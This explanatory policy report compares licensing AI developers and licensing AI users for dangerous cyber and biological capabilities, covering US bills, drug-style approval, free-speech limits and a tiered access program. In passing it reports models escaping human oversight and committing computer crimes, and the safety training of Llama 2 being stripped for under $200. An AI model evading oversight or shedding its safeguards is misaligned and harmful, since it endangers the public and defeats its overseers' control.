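# Licensing AI Developers or Licensing AI Users for Dangerous Capabilities

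## What a license does and where it could apply to AI

Some artificial intelligence (AI) models can help a person break into computer systems, and some can help with the work of making a biological weapon. A dangerous capability is an ability to give substantial help in causing large-scale harm. Models with such capabilities are also useful to people who defend computer systems or study disease. Governments that want to limit the harm and keep the benefit could use licensing, a long-established policy tool. They could require licenses for the companies that train and release the models, the people who use them, both, or neither. People who agree about the danger still disagree about which option to choose.

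### What counts as a license

A license is permission that someone must obtain before doing something, and that the issuer can refuse, limit or withdraw. For example, a driver needs a license before taking a car on the road, the license may cover cars but not trucks, and the state can take it back. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, groups licenses with permits as formal approval before an activity begins. It describes the process as "go or don't go" and advises governments to use it with restraint, because requiring a license can do economic and social damage while reducing risks.

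People confuse several other tools with licensing. Registration only puts a name on a list. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) gives the example of building contractors, who tell the state their name, address and services but don't have to prove any training. Physicians need a license, so they must meet standards of education and experience before treating anyone. Reporting means telling an authority about something that has happened, as an employer does after a serious accident at work. In an audit, an outsider checks records or conduct against a standard, as an accountant does with a company's books. Liability applies after somebody has been hurt, as when a driver runs a red light, hits a cyclist and has to pay for the injury.

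California has tried to regulate AI with milder tools that don't make developers wait for permission. Its law SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, and an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have added yearly outside audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. One reason to collect reports of harm is that even a perfectly designed safety policy will miss some of it, according to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The argument for requiring a license is that some harms are too severe to deal with afterwards. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, names this worry as a main reason for supporting licensing over liability.

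The terms "license," "certified" and "register" are used inconsistently. A "certified nurse aide" in the United States usually cannot do the job without the certificate, so the National Governors Association counts the occupation as licensed. Smith describes AI licensing as a system in which developers "register" with a government body that then tells them what practices to follow. That is a license only if the body can refuse to register a developer. The "license" that comes with a downloadable AI model is a set of copyright and contract terms from the developer, not a government permission.

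### From chips to use

A model passes through many hands before anyone can misuse it, and a government could ask for a license at each point.

The earliest point at which a license could apply is the supply of specialized chips that large models need. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that this supply depends on very few companies. The five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all of the leading-edge ones, three companies make most of the fast memory inside them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most complex machine used in the factory. The United States already controls exports of advanced chips to China. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious design, in which chips will not carry out a very large training run without a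 digital license from some authority. The authority would issue the license to developers that had passed an audit. The license could expire, so the authority could revoke it by not renewing it. The OECD generally dislikes expiring licenses because they add burden and create opportunities for corruption, and it prefers inspections. In the strictest version of the chip license, the hardware does not work at all without a valid code, which would let the authority shut it off remotely.

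The chips go into data centers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Their customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use. A data center license could require the owner to guard the site against theft and hacking, and to find out which customer is about to start a large run.

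The next stage is training, in which a developer feeds a model enormous amounts of data and computers adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Lawmakers often use the amount of computation as a rough proxy for what the model will be able to do, because nobody can test a model before it exists. According to Epoch AI, the European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). Epoch AI lists 33 models from 12 developers at or above that threshold. The list stops around the middle of 2025, and another 22 models might have belonged on it. Any such count also goes out of date quickly, because the threshold is fixed while the computation that a dollar buys has doubled about every two and a half years.

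The group at the very top is smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies could train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and each did so once or twice a year. Smith proposes that a regulator make permission to train conditional on information security, plans for dealing with insiders who might leak the weights, and tests for dangerous capabilities at intervals during the run. Smith concedes that the science of such tests was "in its infancy" in 2024.

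After training a model, the developer decides whether to publish its weights. One company's decision to publish can give any number of people access to the model. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the best-known site for sharing models, counted more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in 2025. Many of those models are modified copies of a much smaller number of originals. A license to release could require evidence that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, or that its safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to remove them through further training.

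A host runs the model on its own servers and answers requests over the internet. The host is often the developer, but anyone with the hardware can host a model whose weights are published. Contrary Research's *OpenRouter* (2026) reports that one marketplace was passing requests to more than 80 hosts in August 2026. That figure is a minimum because it excludes companies that run models privately. A regulator could require hosts to check who their customers are, keep records and cut off abusers.

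The last group a license could cover is users. OpenAI alone serves around one billion people. A user license would not have to cover most of them, because someone who wants help with a cover letter has no use for a dangerous capability. It would apply to people who need such a capability for their work, such as security testers and virologists, and it could require proof of identity, a stated purpose, and an employer who takes responsibility for the work. Trusted access programs, in which AI companies loosen a model's safeguards for users whose identity and purpose they have checked, are user licenses in this sense, even though no government issues them.

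The number of actors therefore ranges from a handful of frontier developers to a billion users. A regulator could know every frontier developer by name and still not know what a particular user intends. People who look at who is asking and why could judge that, but they would have far more cases to review.

### Companies, products, people and purposes

"License the developers" and "license the users" can each mean several things. Aviation shows the differences well because its regulators license almost everything separately.

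In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation. Its *Certification* page sets out three approvals for aircraft. A type certificate approves a design, a production certificate approves a manufacturer to build copies of it, and an airworthiness certificate covers the individual aircraft. The FAA's *Production Certificates* page explains that the agency audits a manufacturer's quality system before granting a production certificate, so an audit can be part of licensing.

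Pilots also need permission to fly. Under the pilot rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, nobody may serve as a required pilot without a pilot certificate, or use one that has expired or that the FAA has suspended or revoked. According to the FAA, pilots of large or jet-powered aircraft also need a "type rating," which ties their permission to a product. Under the eCFR's *§ 119.33 General requirements*, an airline needs a company certificate and specifications for each kind of operation it conducts. Permission can also be limited to certain purposes. For example, an experimental certificate can allow an aircraft to fly for research or crew training but not for general business.

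A company license for AI would resemble the manufacturer's or the airline's certificate. The regulator would look at the organization, its security and its record, and the approval would carry over from one model to the next. A release license would resemble the type certificate, because it would cover one model and what that model can do. A personal license would follow the researcher from one model to another, unless the regulator added something like a type rating. A purpose license would let a hospital laboratory use a model's full biological abilities only for vaccine work.

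A license for a single training run is closer to the construction permit that a nuclear plant needs before it can apply to operate than to any aircraft certificate. For this reason, *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) draws on aviation, drug and nuclear regulation together. It describes a system with separate approvals for training a model, releasing its weights, and providing access through an API, the interface by which outside software sends requests to a hosted model.

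The number of licenses an AI model should require is an open question. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model there and a third to offer the model to customers. A government could instead issue one license at the start and attach conditions to the later stages. Or it could require a license only at deployment and refuse it to any company that had trained the model carelessly. Smith objects to looking only at deployment because a foreign government could steal a model during training, before any license applied.

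Pilot licensing also shows that a government can license individuals in large numbers. The United States had 887,519 active pilots at the end of 2025, including 370,286 students, according to Ryan in *FAA Pilot Population Climbs Again In 2025*. But a flight test mostly measures competence, whereas an AI user license meant to prevent misuse has to judge intentions, and the worst case is a skilled applicant with bad ones. Model weights can also be copied quickly and for almost nothing, unlike an airliner.

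### Dual-use skills and control of access

Most dangerous capabilities are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. If they were useful only for harm, developers could leave them out and there would be little to license. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, lists cyberattacks and biological risks among the harms that grow as models improve.

An AI model that finds security flaws in a program can help the company that maintains the program repair them, or help a thief break in. Finding the flaw takes the same work in both cases. In biology, a model might predict how a change in a virus's genes affects its ability to infect human cells. A laboratory could use the prediction to design a vaccine against next year's strain, but someone else could use it to choose a change that makes the virus more infectious.

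This is why many people want to regulate uses rather than the technology. *From Turing to Tomorrow* treats that as a common objection to frontier regulation and replies that developers know more about what their models can do, and that only they can alter the training data or teach the model to refuse. Developers do have that control, but it doesn't help with the thief and the repairer, since a model that refuses both fails the repairer.

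Dual-use work poses a problem for user licensing. Nebraska, in a test that the National Governors Association reproduces, considers a license most appropriate when the potential harm is serious, practitioners work too independently for close supervision, the state can clearly define the licensed work, and the general public doesn't already do that work. Hacking and virus design meet the harm criterion and probably the independence criterion. Defining the licensed work is much harder, because looking for flaws in code is also an ordinary part of programming.

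A user license depends on someone being able to turn away unlicensed users. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer or an approved host. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that such a host can watch for suspicious activity, limit the rate of requests, revoke an account, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement, and the developer loses all those powers over that copy. Users can then remove the safeguards built into the model. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Researchers have also removed the safeguards from a closed model through its developer's customization service, but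 in that case the developer can notice and shut the customer out.

Open weights let a hospital run a model without sending patient data to anyone, let researchers repeat each other's experiments, and let a small firm avoid depending on a large one. Toh and Jain would keep those benefits for less capable models and require identity checks for access to the most capable. But in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models only six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, a license to use a given hacking ability controls access for about half a year, unless something keeps developers from publishing the weights of an equally capable model.

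Four positions follow:

- **License developers:** the companies able to build dangerous models should need permission to train or release them, because they are few and everything downstream depends on what they do.
- **License users:** developers may build the models, but anyone who wants a dangerous capability should first have to show who they are and what it is for.
- **License both:** user checks fail once the weights are public, and developer checks cannot tell a defender from an attacker, so each needs the other.
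- **License neither:** governments should rely on disclosure, audits, liability and the criminal law, because requiring permission in advance would cost more in lost research and competition than it would prevent in harm.

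## The case for licensing developers

Supporters of developer licenses argue that frontier developers are few enough for a modest government office to get to know them all well. Only those companies have the weights before release, the training records, and the staff who can retrain a model that turns out to be too good at designing viruses. Before release, a dangerous model is also on servers that one company controls, so a regulator could keep it from everyone by refusing a single license.

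Supporters also argue that companies have an incentive to release dangerous models. A company that does so collects the revenue while others bear most of the damage, and a company that waits loses customers to one that doesn't. In September 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders listed past pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and argued that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up these pledges. In a letter to the Senate the same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups argued that AI companies should not set their own safety rules. The groups cited incidents over the summer in which models had escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes.

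The groups behind that letter asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, but not licenses. Someone could accept their whole argument and still prefer inspections and fines. The case for going further and requiring licenses depends on harm being irreversible, since a fine can't recall published weights or an engineered virus.

### Three problems and three building blocks

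*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) presents an early and detailed version of this case. Its contributors came from universities and policy institutes, as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper notes that contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it. It identifies three problems that make frontier models hard to regulate.

The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that dangerous abilities can appear during training without anyone predicting or noticing them. Developers train a model on a broad task, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what it has learned. The "deployment safety problem" is that a developer can't reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is deployed. The "proliferation problem" is that models can spread quickly, which lets people get around the original developer's safeguards.

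Unexpected capabilities are a reason to test models during and after training, and misuse is a reason to check safeguards before release. Proliferation is a reason to guard the weights from the start, since a thief gets the model without any of its safeguards. But unexpected capabilities also weaken the case for licensing, because if they can go undetected, a regulator can test a dangerous model, find nothing and approve it.

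Anderljung and colleagues respond with three building blocks:

- **Standards:** a process that brings in many interested parties and sets safety requirements for developers, which it can revise quickly.
- **Visibility:** registration, reporting and protection for whistleblowers, so that regulators know what developers are building.
- **Compliance:** ways to make developers follow the standards.

The paper presents licensing as one of several options in its third block. Voluntary certification might help but would probably not be enough. A government could give a supervisory authority the power to find and punish violations, or it could license "the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier models. That wording supports a license to release more firmly than a license to train. The paper also warns that overregulation could stifle innovation, and that rules made too slowly could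 lag behind the technology.

The proposal's scope has a gap that matters for biology. It covers general-purpose models that could have dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone has shown that they do, but excludes specialized models, even plainly dangerous ones. The paper's example is a drug-discovery system that researchers set to look for poisons. It identified more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. The proposal would leave such systems to separate, targeted rules, so a frontier license alone would not cover them.

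Congress had already heard the idea in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the license. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for AI legislation that, as Smith recounts, called for licensing advanced models. When they introduced a bill in 2025, they left out the licensing requirement.

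### How a developer license would work

The closest existing system to developer licensing is the approval of new drugs. A drugmaker cannot sell a new drug until it has run experiments that satisfy a government agency, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Scholars call this approval regulation. An AI version might apply to companies planning large new models.

The licensing process starts when a company calculates that a training run will need more computation than the legal threshold. Two of the bills now in Congress use a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European Union's figure.

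To apply for a license, the company tells the regulator where it will train the model, how it will protect the weights, and what it will do if a test goes badly. A drug maker takes a similar step before testing a drug on people, and the FDA then has 30 days to object.

Testers gather safety evidence by trying to get the model to do dangerous things, such as planning an attack on a power grid, both during training and before release. Anderljung and colleagues want the testers to include outside experts as well as the developer's staff. In drug regulation, the manufacturer pays for the trials and the agency checks the data. This saves public money but leaves the regulator dependent on what the company chose to measure.

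The regulator has more options than approving or rejecting a model. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range from unrestricted release to no release, with release under added safeguards in between. For example, the regulator might approve a model for general use but require that its strongest hacking abilities stay switched off.

Smith expects many licensed models to show new abilities or weaknesses after release, and suggests that a license could require developers to monitor their models' inputs and outputs. A license could also require the developer to check the identity of anyone who wants a dangerous capability, which would let a government create user licenses without issuing any itself.

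A regulator has to inspect the company to check that it does what it promised. Smith considers three possible regulators. The Commerce Department has experience with export controls and AI testing. The Energy Department has national laboratories, powerful computers and long experience keeping nuclear secrets. A new agency could concentrate on the job but would have to hire all its staff in a field where most experts work for companies or universities.

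If a developer breaks the conditions of its license, the regulator withdraws the license. Withdrawal can end access to a closed model but not to copies of an open-weight model that people already have, so the most demanding review has to come before the developer publishes the weights.

Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality in a regulator, and drug approval is a worrying precedent. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application within ten months of accepting it. In cyber capabilities, open-weight models trail closed ones by less than ten months, so an equivalent model could be free to download before such a review ended. If developers needed a license to release a model, the regulator would have to decide within weeks, or the requirement would have to cover open-weight developers too.

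### The proposals in Congress

Four US proposals would give the government more control over frontier developers, but they differ most clearly in what happens if officials do nothing. A company that needs a license has to wait, while a company subject only to a power to block can go ahead. Press accounts sometimes miss this difference and describe all four proposals as requiring permission.

The four proposals are the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Ban Superintelligence Act of 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and a Senate draft described in September in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). None had become law by mid-November 2026. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

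| Proposal | Who it covers | What developers must do first | Power to stop a model | Penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Join Energy Department testing before deployment | None based on test results | At least $1 million a day | No action between referral to committee in September 2025 and June 2026 |
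| Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | Developers of "advanced" AI, as a new department defines it | Get a permit to develop and approval to deploy | Refusal; permanent ban on superintelligence | Up to 20 years in prison; 10-year bans from the industry | Unveiled September 23, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Publish a report on each new model; larger companies also register and publish a safety framework | Emergency orders | Up to $10 million a day, and 10 years in prison, for defying an order | House bill; text dated July 22, 2026 |
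| Senate draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Block releases judged unsafe | Not public | No published text as of September 14, 2026 |

#### Testing without a veto

Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing program in the Energy Department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described it as forcing developers to submit models for government testing before they reach the market. The bill would forbid anyone to deploy a covered system, including by publishing its weights, without taking part in the program. The Energy Secretary could demand the system's code, training data and weights.

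But the text gives the Secretary no power to refuse permission. A developer that joins the program and hands over what the Secretary requests has complied, even if the test results are very bad. The program would give the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. This makes it compulsory testing rather than licensing as defined here.

The sponsors deferred the decision on permanent oversight. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for it, including recommendations on licensing. The program would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalization, and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Secretary could propose a new definition of a covered system, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, which would make it hard for the definition to keep up with cheaper training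 methods. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill had not moved since the Senate referred it to committee on the day it was introduced.

#### A permit to train

The Ban Superintelligence Act is the only one of the four with a full developer license. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on advanced AI. Developers would have to give its secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers. The secretary would set the threshold for "advanced" and could move it as the technology changed. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that finished systems would also need federal approval before deployment, and that development of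 the most advanced systems would pause until the department had written its rules.

The permit comes with a permanent ban on superintelligence, and the definition of superintelligence determines where the ban begins. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti's account uses only "exceeds." A model that equals people at many kinds of office work could fall under the wider definition, in which case it would be banned even if its developer had a permit.

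The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies that broke the law would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty." The bill's supporters include a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won the November elections, but Wilkins writes that support from the party's moderates is uncertain.

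#### Licensed evaluators and emergency orders

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act after working on a draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Two of the act's provisions look like developer licenses.

A registration rule requires "large" developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing or running a frontier model. A developer is large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The statement covers details such as ownership and contact information. Officials have no stated ground for rejecting a developer that files a truthful statement, and the penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of that size.

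The other provision creates licenses for independent evaluators rather than developers. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether their safety practices are adequate. The evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. It can lose its license if models it approved prove inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer failed to act. Evaluators report directly to the government as well as to the company at least every six months, and they cover models the company uses only internally.

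This arrangement spares the government from hiring every expert it needs. It also leaves the release decision with the developer. The developer must answer a critical report within 14 days, and the evaluator then gives a signed opinion on whether the answer is good enough. The developer does not need a favorable opinion to release. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

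The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could do so only if there is a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model would also have to do one of several things, such as give help that is not publicly available with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control.

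An order would at first be provisional and last up to 45 days. The Secretary normally has to warn the company first and let it fix the problem, but can skip the warning if the danger is too close. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with fresh findings. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

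The Secretary could restrict a model for particular people, purposes or channels of access. An order could, for example, keep a model available to hospitals while limiting its hacking abilities to approved security firms. Such an order is aimed at the developer but works as a temporary limit on users. Orders also extend by default to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs (distillation). They bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, but not someone who has already downloaded the weights and works alone.

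Parts of the bill would limit the government's power to regulate AI. Officials could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them, so they could not extend the bill to a dangerous model trained cheaply. The emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. States could no longer address catastrophic risk by requiring developers to get approval for a model, which would rule out a state developer license for that purpose. They could still regulate users and the businesses that deploy AI, so a state user license would remain possible. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July text has no such time limit.

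#### A power to block

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating the Senate draft, which would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might gain the power to ask developers for proof of those steps. Stan adds that the government could block certain releases and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

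How close the duty of care comes to a license depends on details the senators had not settled. It would in effect be a license if developers had to submit proof and wait for an answer before releasing a model. If they could release first and answer questions later, officials would have to notice any danger themselves in time to stop it. Klobuchar wants any agreement to make developers work with government experts who verify and test the models, but the negotiators were still arguing over who would run the tests. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week. In October the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee released her own framework, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

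### Whether drug-style approval fits AI

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and leading historian of the FDA, argues with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly. They see four difficulties.

An AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug is. A drug has a fixed formula, while a developer can change a model every week, and customers connect it to tools the developer never tested. The harms are also harder to predict, because drug regulators know roughly what to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often it happens, but nobody has a comparable list or estimates for AI. AI risks can spread from one system or user to others, whereas most drugs harm only the people who take them. Many parties share the work of building and running a model, so no single manufacturer is responsible for all of it.

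Supporters of licensing have good answers to some of these objections. A law can specify which changes require a new assessment. The FRONTIER Act directs officials to write such criteria and gives the release of weights as one example. Smith suggests separate licenses for data centers, training and deployment, which would deal with the division of labor. Risks that spread make a safety trial harder to design, but they also strengthen the case for acting early.

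The uncertainty is harder to resolve. A drug trial works because its patients resemble those who will take the drug later. Tests for misuse have no such sample, because the people of concern study the safeguards and look for ways around them. A regulator can narrow the task by testing for a few named abilities, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen. It could then report that capable testers tried and failed to get that help, which is useful but much weaker than a finding that the model is safe. Carpenter and Ezell don't treat the problem as permanent, and suggest that governments learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods. Hawley and Blumenthal's plan to test first and consider licenses later follows much the same order.

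### Constitutional limits

The other serious objection is legal. American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before someone speaks. If publishing a model is speech, a developer license could be a prior restraint. Congress has never enacted such a license, so no court has ruled on one, and the nearest cases concern software.

In the 1990s the US government required a license to export encryption programs, and treated posting one on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish such a program, sued. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the source code was speech and the licensing scheme an unlawful prior restraint. The ruling is a weak precedent because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, then never did so because the government relaxed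 its rules. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges reasoned that the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

Supporters of licensing can build on the second case. Programmers read source code to learn from each other, but nobody learns much by reading billions of weights, so the government could argue that it is regulating a machine rather than speech. Opponents can reply that researchers publish weights to share knowledge, and that a model's answers are words. The free-speech objection is probably weakest against a license to run a huge training job in a data center and strongest against a license to publish weights.

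A license's design also affects whether it would survive a free-speech challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed advance review only if the censor carries the burden of proof, acts quickly and faces prompt review by a court. The FRONTIER Act meets part of that standard, since the Secretary must justify an order at the hearing and act by fixed deadlines. But for up to 45 days a company could not ask a court to lift a provisional order, except by claiming that the emergency powers are unconstitutional. If judges treated a model as speech, that delay would be an obvious basis for a challenge.

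If a secretary had complete freedom to define "advanced" AI, as in Wilkins's account of the Ban Superintelligence Act, officials could also use licensing to punish critics. The Supreme Court feared this kind of abuse in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988), when it struck down a local law that let a mayor grant or refuse permits for newspaper racks without clear standards. Congress could reduce the risk by specifying in the law which capabilities are dangerous and when a license can be refused.

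Requiring developers to disclose weights and training data raises a question about their property rights. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a pesticide maker's trade secrets are property, but that the government may require their disclosure as a condition of registering a product if the company knows the terms in advance. That reasoning would help the government defend a rule like the one in the Risk Evaluation Act, as long as it handled the secrets according to the terms it had announced.

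## The case for licensing users

A regulator that licenses a developer makes one judgment about a model that many different people will use. Supporters of user licenses argue that misuse depends on who is using the model and why, so regulators should check the users and their purposes. Suppose two people each ask a model to write a program that breaks into a hospital's patient portal. One works for a security company that the hospital has hired to test its defenses, and the other plans to sell the records. Their requests could be identical, and neither the developer nor its regulator could tell from the text which one was the tester.

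Blocking such requests for everyone denies help to testers and vaccine researchers, while allowing them all helps attackers. The facts that distinguish the tester from the thief, such as an employer, a track record and a contract with the hospital, are mostly outside the conversation, but someone can check them.

Blocking already obstructs legitimate work. Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and they sometimes block ordinary programming by mistake. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whose work was blocked one morning by Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic approved the researcher for wider access that afternoon, after learning who the researcher was.

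User licenses also make errors easier to correct, because a company can close the account of someone it wrongly approved. And they let defenders start work on their systems' weaknesses before similar models are widely available. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that within 6 to 12 months many other companies would have models with hacking skills similar to those of Anthropic's model, possibly without safeguards. The value of a user license then depends on how many weaknesses defenders can find and repair in that time.

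### From structured access to a driver's license

The idea of licensing users grew out of "structured access," which the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane introduced in 2022. As Toh and Jain summarize it, the developer keeps the model and offers its abilities only through an interface it controls. In 2023 Irene Solaiman described a range of options between a fully closed model and a fully open one. The same year Elizabeth Seger and colleagues recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable models and suggested staged release and gated access instead.

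These proposals all concern how a developer releases its model. A user license adds a rule about who qualifies to use it. The two proposals that go furthest toward such a rule differ on almost everything else.

*The AI Driver's Licence*, written when GPT-4o was among the strongest models, proposes requiring people to pass a course before using an advanced AI system. An international standards body such as ISO would set the requirements. Independent organizations would issue the licenses, and governments would audit those organizations. Companies offering the models would face penalties if they didn't check that their customers held a license. The course would probably be online, take roughly 5 to 12 hours, and end in an exam. One license would cover every advanced system and normally last for life, though the proposal allows that fast progress might justify an expiry date.

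A course can make careless people more careful, but it would do little against deliberate misuse, because somebody planning an attack can pass an exam on ethics. The proposal also compares AI with firearms in Switzerland, where applicants undergo background checks. That comparison fits the problem of deliberate misuse better, but the proposal rejects background checks for now because they would add cost and delay and make the policy less popular.

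The proposal's scope is also odd. It would cover whatever the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, including software for hiring and credit scoring. Many recruiters would therefore need a license, but a hacker using a general-purpose model might not. A hostile commenter predicted that officials would enforce arbitrary rules written by committees and pressure groups, and that the license would mostly hold back business competitors. The proposal concedes that users could turn to systems abroad.

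Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access based on the models rather than the people using them. The lowest tier, for learning, would offer models with deliberately limited abilities, which anyone could use anonymously or download. The middle tier, for research and development, would add registration and identity checks as models become more capable. The top tier, for frontier models, would be open only to vetted organizations, with all use recorded and no downloadable weights.

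They score each model on four measures: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the stakes of the field it works in (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). Each measure points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one decides:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A developer therefore can't get a powerful model into the open tier by calling it educational. A second rule caps the breadth of access, which runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download). The cap falls as capability, autonomy or stakes rise, and rises with demonstrated safety. Toh and Jain don't give numbers for the cap, so whoever runs the system would have to set it. They would prefer that independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, run the system rather than the companies.

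The paper says much less about vetting people. It proposes granting frontier access on grounds such as legitimate need and organizational responsibility, but an official reviewing applications would still have to work out what counts as proof, as Anthropic has had to do.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* amounts to a private user license. Users don't need it to review their own code, repair known flaws or sort through security alerts, but they may need it when the model's safeguards block riskier work, such as writing an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw). Anthropic launched the program in April 2026 with a single level of access and replaced that with three tiers on October 6.

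| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted work** | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, building ways to detect intruders, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorized penetration tests (simulated attacks), writing exploits and other offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
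| **Who can apply** | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| **Evidence** | Identity or business verification; a description of the work | The same, plus proof of a real testing team or business | The same verification, plus authority to test such systems and details of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| **Users** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Security conditions** | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced every seven days; stricter rules from December 15, 2026 | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, controls on outgoing network traffic, background checks | All the Red Team conditions, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
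| **Target review time** | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

From December 15, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login and prohibit long-lived access keys, the codes that let users' software connect to the model. For the two upper tiers, Anthropic's application checklist accepts keys that the customer replaces weekly, but its setup guide says to turn keys off.

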